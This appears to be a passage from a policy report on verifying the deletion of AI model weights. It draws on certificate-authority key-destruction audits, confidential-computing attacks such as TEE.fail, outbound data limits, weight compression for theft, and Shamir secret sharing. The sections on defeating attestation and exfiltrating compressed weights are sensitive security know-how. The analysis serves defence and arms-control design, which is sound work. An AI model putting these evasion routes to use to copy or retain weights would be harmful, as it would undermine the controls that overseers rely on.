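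Another participant objected that thieves might one day steal any root key, yet nobody proposed destroying them all. But CAs need their root keys to do business, whereas they could replace the faulty subordinates. Once a CA has replaced a key, keeping the old one brings a small risk and almost no benefit. The same would be true of the key to a model that its owner had honestly given up.

Customers had more practical complaints. Mark Arnott, who looked after healthcare systems, had five days to replace just over 300 certificates. The work involved more than 30 people at several organisations, and one partner needed 30 days' notice because its software accepted only particular certificates. Siemens had about 700,000 affected certificates on smart cards, most or all of them for email and logging in, not for websites. A quick solution would have put much of the burden on these customers, although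 they hadn't caused the problem.

The rules gave CAs seven days to revoke the certificates. Ben Wilson replied for Mozilla that it would not enforce the deadline, because mass revocation within a week might do more harm than the mistake itself. CAs that took longer would have to file a further incident report, and Mozilla still expected them to replace the certificates and destroy the keys. Fuentes offered to revoke WISeKey's certificates on time, reissue them for three months with the same keys and without the mark, and then destroy the keys. Sleevi at first overlooked the promise to destroy the keys, but called the plan "meaningfully different" after Fuentes repeated it. Sleevi later wrote that waiting a year to destroy a key would be unacceptable and nine months highly questionable.

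If a week was too short for email certificates, a government whose hospitals or armed forces used a banned model would surely ask for longer. The delay may be reasonable, but it gives the owner a good excuse for still having the key. An agreement could set a date for destruction and put the key under joint guard until then.

### GlobalSign's nineteen keys

GlobalSign, one of the 14 CAs, promised to deal first with subordinate CAs whose keys were held by other organisations. Its security chief, Arvid Vermote, asked the browser makers what evidence they wanted, because GlobalSign had held destruction ceremonies both with and without an outside auditor. Sleevi asked for an independently witnessed ceremony and a formal report. He suggested that a CA might not need the report if it ran the subordinate itself and the faulty certificate would expire within a year.

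Ernst & Young's *Independent Assurance Report*, dated 16 October 2020, covers the destruction of 19 of GlobalSign's subordinate CA keys. The report doesn't mention the July dispute, but its file name includes 1649937, the number of the incident Sleevi opened against GlobalSign. GlobalSign held the ceremonies on 28 July, 3 August, 26 August and 16 September, at more than one location. The last took place 11 weeks after Sleevi's message.

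In the first part of the document, dated 16 October, Ernst & Young gives its opinion. In the second, signed by Vermote a day earlier, GlobalSign's management asserts that it has securely destroyed the keys. Management says it followed its published policies and carried out every procedure in its scripts, in a physically secure place, with trusted staff who each controlled only part of the process. An appendix identifies every key by its CA's name and a 20-byte identifier.

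The auditors reviewed the scripts, tested the controls during the destruction and observed all the procedures on the four dates to check that they followed the scripts. They concluded that management's assertion was "fairly stated, in all material respects", under criterion 4.6 of WebTrust version 2.2. They worked to reasonable assurance, which in auditing means high confidence but not certainty.

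This is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, because outsiders watched each ceremony and a named partner signed the opinion. But Ernst & Young gives an opinion only on what GlobalSign's management chose to assert. The report omits how many copies of each key existed, which devices or backups held them, where the ceremonies took place, and which keys GlobalSign destroyed on which day. The scripts presumably contain most of this, but the report doesn't reproduce them. A reader can see which keys GlobalSign says it destroyed, but can't check whether it found every copy. IANA publishes far more about its ceremonies.

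The two parts also describe the destruction slightly differently. At one point management refers to controls over destroying "cryptographic hardware", where the auditors refer to destroying keys. That may be loose drafting, since both parts mention keys elsewhere. The difference could matter in an arms control agreement, because an HSM that has only been zeroized might go back into service.

The opinion also covers only a short period, beginning on 28 July 2020, although many of the keys were older, judging by CA names that include the years 2018 and 2019. Three of the CAs are named after other organisations, including the commodities trader Trafigura, and the report doesn't identify who had held their keys. If an administrator had copied a key in 2019, the auditors could still have watched a flawless ceremony in 2020 and written the same opinion. GlobalSign's regular audits may provide evidence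 about those earlier years, but a reader would have to find and combine them.

Oscar Conesa similarly wrote in the July discussion that, for subordinates run by outside companies, an audited destruction could not guarantee that every copy of the key was gone, but it would show that the CA had done everything in its power. That might be enough for a browser maker, which can remove a CA from its root store if something goes wrong later, but a government has no comparable remedy against a rival that kept a copy of a model.

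### Who can punish the auditor

The value of an audit opinion also depends on what happens to an auditor who gets it wrong. In *Key-destruction audit web-trust vs. ETSI*, Buschart (2020), who worked on Siemens's certificates, asked Sleevi why he trusted WebTrust audits more than those based on the criteria of ETSI, a European standards body. Buschart thought the two sets of requirements were much alike.

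Sleevi answered that the difference came from the auditors' profession. WebTrust auditors are accountants who follow detailed standards for choosing samples and wording reports. They can be censured or lose their qualification for a misleading statement, and the WebTrust programme also licenses and reviews them. In his view, ETSI auditors work through a checklist for European government supervisors and risk little if they do it badly. Buschart thought most of these faults would be easy to correct, but Sleevi doubted it because ETSI had designed its audits for regulators, not browser makers. This was one side of a long argument, and auditors who used the ETSI criteria would no doubt have described their work differently.

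A professional body can discipline an accountant who helps a company deceive browser makers, but it would have much less power over an auditor whose government wanted to keep a model and would protect anyone who helped. Each side in an AI agreement would therefore want its own auditors present, or auditors from a country that neither side controls.

### Audits from cradle to grave

A few months after the dispute, Mozilla set out to close the gap before the final ceremony. In *Cradle-to-Grave Contiguous Audits*, Wilson (2020) proposed that version 2.7.1 of Mozilla's policy require CAs to undergo audits at least once a year, with no gaps, from the day they generated a key. The duty would end when Mozilla's root store no longer trusted the CA's certificate, or when "all copies of the CA private key have been completely destroyed" and a qualified auditor had reported on the destruction, whichever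 came first. Wilson's February 2021 wording added that the rule applied to subordinate CAs as well as roots. Mozilla adopted the rule that year and has revised its policy since.

Sleevi told the list that some CAs had stopped their audits once they stopped issuing website certificates, even though browsers still trusted them. Others had asked Mozilla to remove a root and expected to be free of the rules the next day. Under the new rule, a CA could end its audits sooner by destroying the key.

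A CA representative named Bruce then asked about keys that didn't yet belong to any CA. Companies often generate keys in batches and assign them days or years later. Wilson replied that the rule should cover these keys too, because a company might generate thousands at once, use some of them years afterwards and never use the rest. He described what he called an "audited chain of custody":

1. An auditor reviews the record of the ceremony at which the company generated the keys.
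2. The company keeps a list of the keys in each section of an HSM, with an identifier for each.
3. Every year an auditor examines the storage and access records for the HSM and checks which keys the company has put to use.
4. When the company destroys a key, or zeroizes the HSM at the end of its life, an auditor's statement covers the destruction.

For a model, the list would have to include every master key in the HSM, even those recorded as unused, because any of them could have wrapped the model's data key.

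How much a destruction report proves depends on the custody record before it. Suppose two developers each destroy a master key, using the same type of HSM, the same script and the same audit firm. Inspectors have followed the first key since its creation and accounted for every backup. The second developer generated its key privately and called in the auditors only for the destruction. The two reports could be identical, but the first would support a claim that no copy exists, while the second would show only that certain devices no longer hold the key.

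Annual audits still leave months when no auditor is present. During the July dispute, Sleevi had dismissed an audit of a single moment because a CA could change its configuration as soon as the auditors left. An audit of a whole year is better because it also uses records from the months between visits, but the CA keeps those records, and an owner determined to copy a key would try to falsify them. For a frontier model, the other side would want its own seals on the HSM or permanent staff beside it.

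Mozilla's rule also lets audits stop while the key still exists. In March 2021 Wilson confirmed that the audit requirement ends when a CA's certificate expires, or when Mozilla adds a revoked subordinate certificate to its blocklist. This makes sense for a signing key because Firefox then rejects anything signed with it. But a key that decrypts model weights works whether or not anyone trusts its holder, so its audits could end only once it is destroyed.

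### Subordinates that outlive the parent key

Hollebeek doubted that destroying its key should release a CA from audits. A subordinate CA signs with its own key, and browsers check its certificate against the parent's public key, which stays in the root store. Subordinates can therefore keep issuing certificates after the parent destroys its private key. The parent might also have subordinates it never disclosed. Hollebeek added that a CA might be leaving the root store because of doubts about its past, which would be a bad time to stop auditing it.

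Jakob Bohm, who ran a software company's IT, replied that destroying a root's key should end the audits of that root only. To show that this could work, he imagined a company that creates a root key, uses it to certify five subordinates and destroys it, all in one ceremony with auditors present. Nobody could then use the root to certify a sixth. Before destroying the key, the company would also sign the status messages and revocation lists it might need in later years, and keep them in audited storage.

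Bohm saw that the company could then never sign anything else with the root, even if the rules changed and required it. The plan's advantage is that the key exists for only a few hours, all of them in front of auditors, so its custody record is very short. A model's master key would have to last longer, because the developer needs it each time a server loads the weights.

Wilson agreed that the exemption should apply only to a CA whose own key had been destroyed, and hoped that nobody would destroy a root key while it might still be needed to revoke a subordinate. He added the sentence on subordinates, asked whether anyone still had concerns, and took silence as agreement. This settled the matter for subordinates that Mozilla knew about, but it didn't reveal the undisclosed ones that Hollebeek had mentioned, because an auditor can't visit a CA that nobody has disclosed. Models can also have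 descendants, such as a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs, that would keep working after the larger model's key was destroyed.

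## Why are model weights harder to keep behind a key than a signing key?

A certificate authority can keep its signing key inside hardware security modules (HSMs) from the key's creation to its destruction. To sign a certificate, a server sends the HSM a 32-byte hash, and the HSM returns a signature, which is 256 bytes long for a 2048-bit RSA key. The server never needs the key, and the signature doesn't reveal it.

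Model weights can't stay in one small device like this. Companies run large models on accelerators, which are chips designed for heavy arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). To produce a single word, the accelerators read billions of weights and multiply other numbers by them. In practice this requires plaintext weights, so the operator has to decrypt the weights into the memory of many chips. Training also requires plaintext weights, and it changes them at every step. If anyone saves a plaintext copy along the way, destroying the master key later won't make that copy unreadable.

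One response would be to build an HSM large enough for a whole model. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose research on a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case. An ordinary HSM contains fairly simple cryptographic circuits, while this module would need the equivalent of a full GPU. Cryptographers have spent decades making sure that an HSM's outputs don't reveal its keys, but nobody has done equivalent work for AI models, whose answers always reveal something about the model. Gekker and colleagues expect a complete module to take several years. Their design keeps the weights in memory that the operator can write to only once, which suits a finished model but not one in training.

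Another option is fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on the weights while they stay encrypted. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, argues that this is computationally demanding but feasible for AI and that it can scale, though the talk gives no figures for a large model. Ganji also warns that someone who can take physical measurements of a chip might extract weights from it even during encrypted computation.

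### Where the plaintext copies arise

Weights start as random numbers, so a model that has barely begun training isn't worth stealing. During training, the developer spreads the weights over thousands of accelerators, and often several groups of accelerators each hold a full set. Servers regularly save checkpoints to disk. When training ends, researchers copy the weights to test the model, study it or train it further.

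Engineers also make compressed versions that store each weight less precisely. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that companies commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their original size. Each group of chips that answers users needs its own copy in memory. Some of these chips belong to companies other than the developer, since Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its cloud and Amazon runs Anthropic's. Gekker and colleagues expect developers to run models on customers' own servers too, if confidential computing can protect the weights there.

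Developers rarely publish how many copies they hold, but a rough estimate is possible for a model with one trillion parameters. Training with Adam, a popular optimiser, typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. A checkpoint can omit the working weight and the gradient, leaving 12 bytes per parameter.

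For serving, the estimate uses the Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-GPU rack that NVIDIA lists as in full production. The rack has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory in total, according to AgentWiki. It could hold ten copies of the model at 2 bytes per parameter, or twenty at 1 byte, if it held nothing else. The table assumes only one copy per rack because the GPUs also need memory for users' conversations. The numbers of checkpoints, research copies and racks are guesses.

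| Where the copies are | Assumption | Copies | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training memory | One full set at 16 bytes per parameter | 1 | 16 TB | 16 TB |
| Checkpoints | One kept per day for 90 days, at 12 bytes | 90 | 12 TB | 1,080 TB |
| Research and evaluation | 20 copies at 2 bytes | 20 | 2 TB | 40 TB |
| Compressed masters on disk | One at half size and one at a quarter | 2 | 1 TB and 0.5 TB | 1.5 TB |
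| Serving memory | 1,000 racks with one half-size copy each | 1,000 | 1 TB | 1,000 TB |

This adds up to about 1,100 copies and 2,100 terabytes. A small developer might have a few dozen copies and a large one many thousands, but in either case one overlooked plaintext copy would defeat the deletion.

Checkpoints and other files on disk are easier to keep behind a key, because one master key can cover them all. Copies in a chip's memory vanish when the chip loses power, so the operator could erase them on the day of the deletion by switching off the racks.

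Destroying the key deletes the weights only if nobody saved a plaintext copy beforehand. If 1,000 racks serve the model for a year, inspectors would have to account for 365,000 rack-days on which somebody might have saved one. IANA, by comparison, normally takes its root key out of the safe four times a year. A crash report may also contain plaintext weights, just as it may contain a data key.

### Which models count as the deleted one?

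Developers also make new models from old ones by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, often to specialise it. Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, but usually only slightly, so the new model keeps almost all of the original's abilities. If an agreement covered only the exact file, a party could fine-tune its model for an hour, keep the result and delete the original.

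A cheaper form of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes separately. For a table of weights W, the developer trains two much smaller tables, B and A, and uses

W′ = W + BA

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used adapters of rank 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers, while B and A together contain 320,000, or about 0.3% as many. Such an adapter is useless without W, so a party could keep it after destroying the key to W. But anyone who had both W′ and the adapter could recover W by subtracting BA from W′.

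Merging creates a similar problem. Developers sometimes average the weights of two related models, W and V, to combine their abilities. A party that has both V and the merged model M = ½(W + V) can calculate W = 2M − V, apart from small rounding errors, even though M looks like a new model. If V is openly available, anyone with M can do this.

An agreement could therefore define the deleted model to include every file computed from its weights that could be used to rebuild the model or something close to it. Checkpoints, compressed versions, fine-tuned models and merged models would all count. The developer could encrypt all these files under the same master key, so that destroying the key would delete them all. Customers who had paid for a fine-tuned version would lose it along with the original.

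Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and the student need not share any weights with the teacher or even have the same design. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an open problem even for a secure weight module, since a perfectly sealed device would still release the model's outputs. A party could also save the teacher's outputs before the deletion and train a student on them afterwards. They would be easy to store, since ten billion words of text take up only about 60 gigabytes.

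How much this matters depends on how well students can perform. Brown and colleagues note that students trained by outsiders, who can only send the teacher questions, typically perform much worse than the teacher. An owner could train a better student, because it can ask as many questions as it likes and see the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible word.

A rule against every model trained on the deleted model's outputs would be far too broad, because people post those outputs online and other developers unintentionally include them in their training data. The parties could instead require developers to delete models they had deliberately trained on large amounts of the deleted model's output. To enforce this, inspectors would probably need those models' training records, as the weights alone may not show where a model's abilities came from.

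### Keeping weights encrypted outside the chip

Developers can reduce the number of places where plaintext weights are exposed by using confidential computing, in which a chip runs software in a protected area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. Engineers call this area a trusted execution environment (TEE) or secure enclave. NVIDIA added the feature to its H100 GPU, and makers of ordinary processors such as Intel and AMD have their own versions. To load an encrypted model, the system would go through roughly these steps:

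1. The server's main processor creates a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and encrypts its memory.
2. The processor and the GPU each sign a statement of their identity and of the software they have loaded.
3. The operator of the HSM checks both statements against a list of approved hardware and software. If they match, the HSM releases the data key to the protected virtual machine.
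4. The protected virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.
5. The GPU decrypts them again and runs the model.

For a deletion agreement, the approved software could be a program with no command for exporting weights. If both sides had examined that program, and nothing else could obtain the data key, they would have evidence that nobody had copied the plaintext. That evidence would come from the chips, so the parties would have less need to trust the developer's staff.

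Companies have focused on protecting models already serving users. Gekker and colleagues list confidential training among the projects that still need work, although training produces the first valuable copies and most of the checkpoints. They also report that there is no industry-wide standard for checking attestations from different makers' chips.

Outsiders would find it hard to check the chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs NVIDIA's system from scattered and incomplete documents. Only one component, the GPU's kernel module, was open source. For parts that experiments couldn't reach, the paper offers reasoned speculation, which a rival government could hardly accept as evidence that a chip doesn't leak weights.

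The protection may also have gaps when a model needs several GPUs. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, quotes the company's release notes as saying that one earlier multi-GPU mode does not encrypt traffic between the GPUs. A reply confirms that someone with physical access might be able to intercept this traffic, but adds that the equipment needed may be hard to get. A state would have much less trouble getting it than a thief.

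### When the chip's owner is the adversary

Confidential computing separates three roles, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains. A cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and a customer controls the data. The customer can keep secrets from the cloud company by trusting the manufacturer. In a deletion agreement, the developer may both run the chip and control the data, and the foreign government that needs protection does neither. The manufacturer may also be subject to the laws of the developer's country.

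In 2025 researchers demonstrated three attacks on these systems, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all of which required physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail worked on machines with DDR5 and affected the latest protected virtual machines from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA's system depends on the main processor's protected virtual machine being trustworthy.

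That last result is the most serious for an agreement. If the owner can defeat attestation as well as extract data from a server, a verifier can't rely on a valid signature to show that a machine is protecting the weights. Step 3 above would then release the data key to a machine that the owner could read.

The manufacturers do not consider this a defect they need to fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. This is a defensible choice for a commercial product, because most cloud customers worry about remote attacks by hackers and dishonest administrators, and large cloud companies have guards at their data centres.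 But guards are no obstacle to a state that wants to keep a forbidden model, since it owns the building and employs them.

Newer hardware closes some of the gaps. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin rack as the first TEE to cover an entire rack, and StorageReview reports that it encrypts every connection between the processors and GPUs, including the links that the earlier mode left unencrypted. The rack still may not be secure against its owner, since TEE.fail succeeded against memory that was already encrypted. A verifier would therefore want independent laboratories to attack the new racks before relying on them. Even if the new racks proved secure, the racks and servers that companies have already bought would remain vulnerable.

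Baker, Kulp and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about security features built into AI chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper. They think such features could eventually give verifiers the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they see severe security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, but point out that physical access for inspectors can often make up for weak technology. If the owner can't open a rack without the other side noticing, attacks that require opening it are much less of a threat.

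### Limits on outbound data

Weights do have one advantage over keys, their large size. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes of data can leave a data centre, an attacker can't steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound traffic in May 2025, so that a theft would take long enough to detect.

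A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate users. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service generates ten 500-word pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes, so one million such users need 30 gigabytes a day. If the data centre's limit were exactly that and a thief could somehow use all of it, sending out a 2-terabyte model would take 67 days.

The operator could lower the limit by compressing the text. Rinberg and colleagues report that programs based on language models can shrink ordinary text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything, compared with about a third for a common program such as gzip. At a tenth of the size, the same million users would need only 3 gigabytes a day, though their computers would have to unpack the text.

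A thief can also compress the weights. Brown and colleagues estimate that an attacker could make a model 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to steal it from months to days. They tested the quality of compressed models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the figures for a trillion-parameter model are uncertain. The table shows how much difference compression makes on each side.

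| Size of the stolen file | Time at 30 GB a day | Time at 3 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (original) | 67 days | 667 days |
| 500 GB (4 times smaller) | 17 days | 167 days |
| 125 GB (16 times smaller) | 4 days | 42 days |
| 20 GB (100 times smaller) | 16 hours | 7 days |

Rinberg and colleagues suggest a much stricter limit for the most capable models. A powerful model would send out only yes-or-no answers, which a weaker model outside would use to improve its own work. In their experiments, the weaker model sent ten questions about each problem. Of the problems that it had failed and the stronger model could solve, it then solved 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

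Much of the improvement seems to have come from the weaker model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 23% with the stronger model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. The stronger model could also refer to the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in normal use. A service that relied on ten-bit answers would probably be much less useful than the full model, so companies would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

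All these calculations concern a thief who works over the network. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who can walk in and copy the weights onto a USB drive, but the owner of a data centre can do that. The owner also controls the network equipment and could secretly raise the limit. Under a deletion agreement, the other side would therefore have to install or inspect the equipment that enforces the limit, and search people and vehicles leaving the site.

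Scher and Thiergart propose a related measure that inspectors could check without seeing any of the developer's code. They would divide accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. A group could still send text to users, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run elsewhere. The measure is meant to stop secret training, but a slow enough connection would also delay anyone copying the weights out.

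A tight limit would be much harder to put around chips that are training a model. In the example above, the chips save a 12-terabyte checkpoint every day, which is 400 times the 30-gigabyte limit, so the boundary would have to enclose the storage as well as the chips.

Encryption can also undermine a limit on outbound data. If a rival or the owner already has the ciphertext outside the data centre, they only need to smuggle out the 32-byte data key, which would pass through any practical limit in an instant. An operator who wants both protections should therefore keep the encrypted weights inside the data centre too, at least while any server holds the data key in usable form.

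### Who gains from keeping a copy

A certificate authority loses very little by destroying a signing key it has replaced, and it has good commercial reasons to prove the destruction to browser makers.

A state that deletes a frontier model loses something that, according to Gekker and colleagues, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the agreement may forbid it to train another. Baker and colleagues observe that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, because acting alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Even a government that would prefer every copy destroyed might keep one in case its rival had kept one too.

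Keeping a copy is also cheap, and running it would not take much hardware. Eight of the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the full 2-terabyte model. That is one-ninth of a rack, far too small for a satellite to detect. But those GPUs could handle only a limited number of requests at once. A government that wanted to run thousands of copies in parallel would need many more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

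More people would also become involved. One administrator could copy the weights, but engineers would have to set up the machine and officials would have to use its output. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews partly because these measures need no new technology, but caution that a programme's effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A government can choose a small, loyal group more easily than a company can, and can threaten anyone who talks.

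If a hidden copy leaked, a forensic watermark that the developer had embedded in the weights might reveal where the copy came from. Brown and colleagues found such watermarks to be cheap and reasonably hard to remove. The other side could then prove that the deletion had been false, but only if the copy was discovered, as with a signed deletion receipt.

A government that had kept a plaintext copy of the weights would be as keen to destroy the key in public as one that had not, so its willingness would be weak evidence that no such copy existed.

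## How could a model be kept under jointly held keys from training to deletion?

A government that doubts its rival's promise to destroy a key could ask to hold part of the key. If nobody can decrypt the weights without that part, the government can prevent decryption by destroying it, even if the rival keeps the rest.

Companies and governments have already tried joint control of a model on a small scale. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for methods that let a model train or run only when all parties agree. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied confidential questions about biology. Their partner OpenMined put both into a secure enclave, where neither side could see what the other had contributed,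 and the evaluation took less than two hours. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rival states could jointly develop cryptographic protocols and HSM interfaces that protect weights without revealing them.

Another form of shared governance gives each party some of the model's parameters. If one party destroyed its parameters, the others would have an incomplete model, which they might be able to repair with further training. If a key is missing, the whole file is unreadable, so they have nothing to repair. Nobody appears to have published a complete design that uses shared keys for deletion. The design below combines known parts, and nobody has tested them together.

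### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist a single number.

Suppose three people want to split the secret number 5 so that any two of them can recover it. They pick a random straight line that has the value 5 at x = 0, such as y = 5 + 3x, and each take one point on it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11:

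- Holder 1 gets 5 + 3 × 1 = 8.
- Holder 2 gets 5 + 3 × 2 = 11, which becomes 0.
- Holder 3 gets 5 + 3 × 3 = 14, which becomes 3.

Holders 1 and 3 can work out the line from their two points. The value changes by 3 − 8 = −5 over two steps, and −5 is the same as 6 modulo 11, so it rises by 3 at each step. One step back from holder 1's point gives 8 − 3 = 5, the secret. Without another share, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 8 at its own point. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, one line passes through that point, and all those lines are equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has.

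To require k holders instead of two, the group uses a curve with more random coefficients:

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (modulo a prime p)

Here D is the secret, and holder i receives q(i). For a 256-bit key, p would be slightly larger than 2^256, so each share is about as long as the key.

Shamir recommended the method for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which describes the parties to an AI agreement well. The group can also issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new curve with the same D. A thief who stole one share before the change and another after it couldn't combine them. But the old shares still work with one another, so deletion has to cover every set of shares the group ever issued.

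### How many holders have to be honest

In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n holders can rebuild the key, so it survives the accidental loss of up to n − k shares. Once n − k + 1 holders have truly destroyed their shares, fewer than k remain and the key can no longer be rebuilt.

Suppose each holder secretly keeps a share with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A 3-of-5 key survives if three, four or five holders keep theirs:

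10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

The table compares this with a single holder and with a scheme that needs all five. The last column assumes each holder has a 5% chance of accidentally losing a share while the model is in use.

| Scheme | Destroyed shares needed | Accidental losses tolerated | Chance the key survives, independent holders | Same, with a 5% chance that all holders keep their shares | Chance of losing the model by accident |
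|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 0.058 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The figure of 0.0003 holds only if the holders are independent. The fifth column adds a 5% chance that something makes all of them keep their shares, such as a secret deal or a flaw in a type of HSM that they all use. The 5-of-5 key then survives about 5% of the time, and adding more holders would barely help. If three holders in a 3-of-5 scheme answer to the same government, that government can preserve the key with a single order, so the scheme is no better than having one holder.

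Requiring every share also makes accidents more likely. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which counting the votes required the keys of all three trustees. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, recounts that one trustee permanently lost his key, so nobody could decrypt the result. The month-long vote was meant to fill seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*. The association then adopted a 2-of-3 scheme and clearer written procedures for trustees, as Graham Turner reported.

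A 2-of-3 scheme has a serious drawback for a deletion agreement, because the other two holders could still rebuild the key after the rival government destroyed its share. If any k of n shares can rebuild the key, the rival can be sure of the deletion only if it holds at least n − k + 1 of them. When the scheme requires every share, holding one is enough.

The parties could get most of both benefits by using two levels. Three holders, say the owner's government, a rival government and a neutral state, would each have a key, and all three keys would be required. Each holder would keep its key in an HSM and split a backup among three of its own vaults, so that the shares from any two could restore the key. If each vault had a 5% chance of losing its share, a holder whose HSM had failed would have only about a 0.7% chance of being unable to restore its key.

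This arrangement lets each holder delete the model whenever it likes, including during a dispute. Shamir warned that such a veto can paralyse a group. If both rivals had models under the scheme, each could retaliate by deleting the other's, which might discourage abuse. A government whose armed forces relied on a model would probably still refuse to give a rival that power. It might accept a 3-of-5 scheme instead, but the rival would have to trust some of the other holders.

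### Using a key without assembling it

Shamir describes a company that signs its cheques with a secret key split among cards held by its executives. The signing device accepts any three of the cards, assembles a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. The device contains no secret between signatures, which is why Shamir says nobody needs to protect it from inspection. But it has the whole key while it signs, and a rigged device could keep it. Destroying the executives' cards would then not destroy the key. The same could happen to a model's master key whenever a server loaded the weights.

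Threshold decryption avoids assembling the key. In the elliptic-curve scheme of Hao and colleagues, for example, a device recovers the secret value S by multiplying the stored point R by its private key x. Three holders could instead each have one part of x, with x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Each multiplies R by its own part, and somebody adds the results:

x₁·R + x₂·R + x₃·R = x·R = S

Nobody ever has to know x. The holders can even create their parts separately, so that x never exists in one place. *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), a talk at the industry conference ICMC, describes the purpose of such schemes as spreading keys over several parties "without ever reconstructing the keys".

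AES would resist quantum computers better than elliptic-curve encryption, but an AES key is much harder to use while it is split among several holders. AES scrambles each 16-byte block in 14 rounds, and every round puts each byte through a substitution that is hard to compute from separate shares. To encrypt or decrypt a 32-byte data key, which fills two blocks, the holders would have to carry out 448 of these substitutions jointly, normally exchanging messages as they went.

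Standards for jointly held keys are at an early stage. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invite cryptographers to submit designs for shared decryption, key generation and random number generation, including for AES. They ask for proofs that a scheme stays secure when some participants actively cheat. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks between 30 September and 13 October 2026, with full submissions to follow. The call is meant to gather reference material, so a finished standard may be years away.

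The three holders of a model's keys could use something simpler and split each data key instead. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the holders' own AES keys, which together do the job of the master key. For each checkpoint, every holder's HSM generates a random part of the data key, and the cluster of accelerators adds the parts bit by bit without carrying:

d = d₁ ⊕ d₂ ⊕ d₃

Each HSM then encrypts its part under its own key, cᵢ = E_mᵢ(dᵢ), for storage. All three HSMs have to decrypt their parts to load the checkpoint. Any two parts reveal nothing about d, so destroying m₁, m₂ or m₃ makes every checkpoint unreadable. The holders need only ordinary AES, and they never combine their keys.

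The drawback is that all three HSMs must be working whenever a server needs to load the model. The scheme also protects only the holders' keys. The complete data key d must still exist inside the cluster, where a machine that doesn't follow the protocol could copy it.

### From the first checkpoint to the last ceremony

The whole scheme would work as follows:

1. Before training starts, the three holders meet in front of witnesses. Each generates its key in its own HSM, lists every backup, and has the HSM encrypt a set of random test numbers, which the witnesses keep.
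2. The holders inspect the cluster and agree on a list of its machines and the software they may run.
3. Whenever the cluster saves a checkpoint, the HSMs contribute the parts of a fresh data key, and the cluster writes only ciphertext to disk.
4. When a machine needs a checkpoint, it sends each HSM a signed statement of its identity and software. Each HSM checks the statement against the list, records the request in a shared log and sends its part of the data key.
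5. To delete the model, the holders switch off the cluster and destroy their keys, including every backup share and every HSM that held a key.
6. Afterwards, inspectors compare the log with the list of machines and examine the equipment before it leaves the site.

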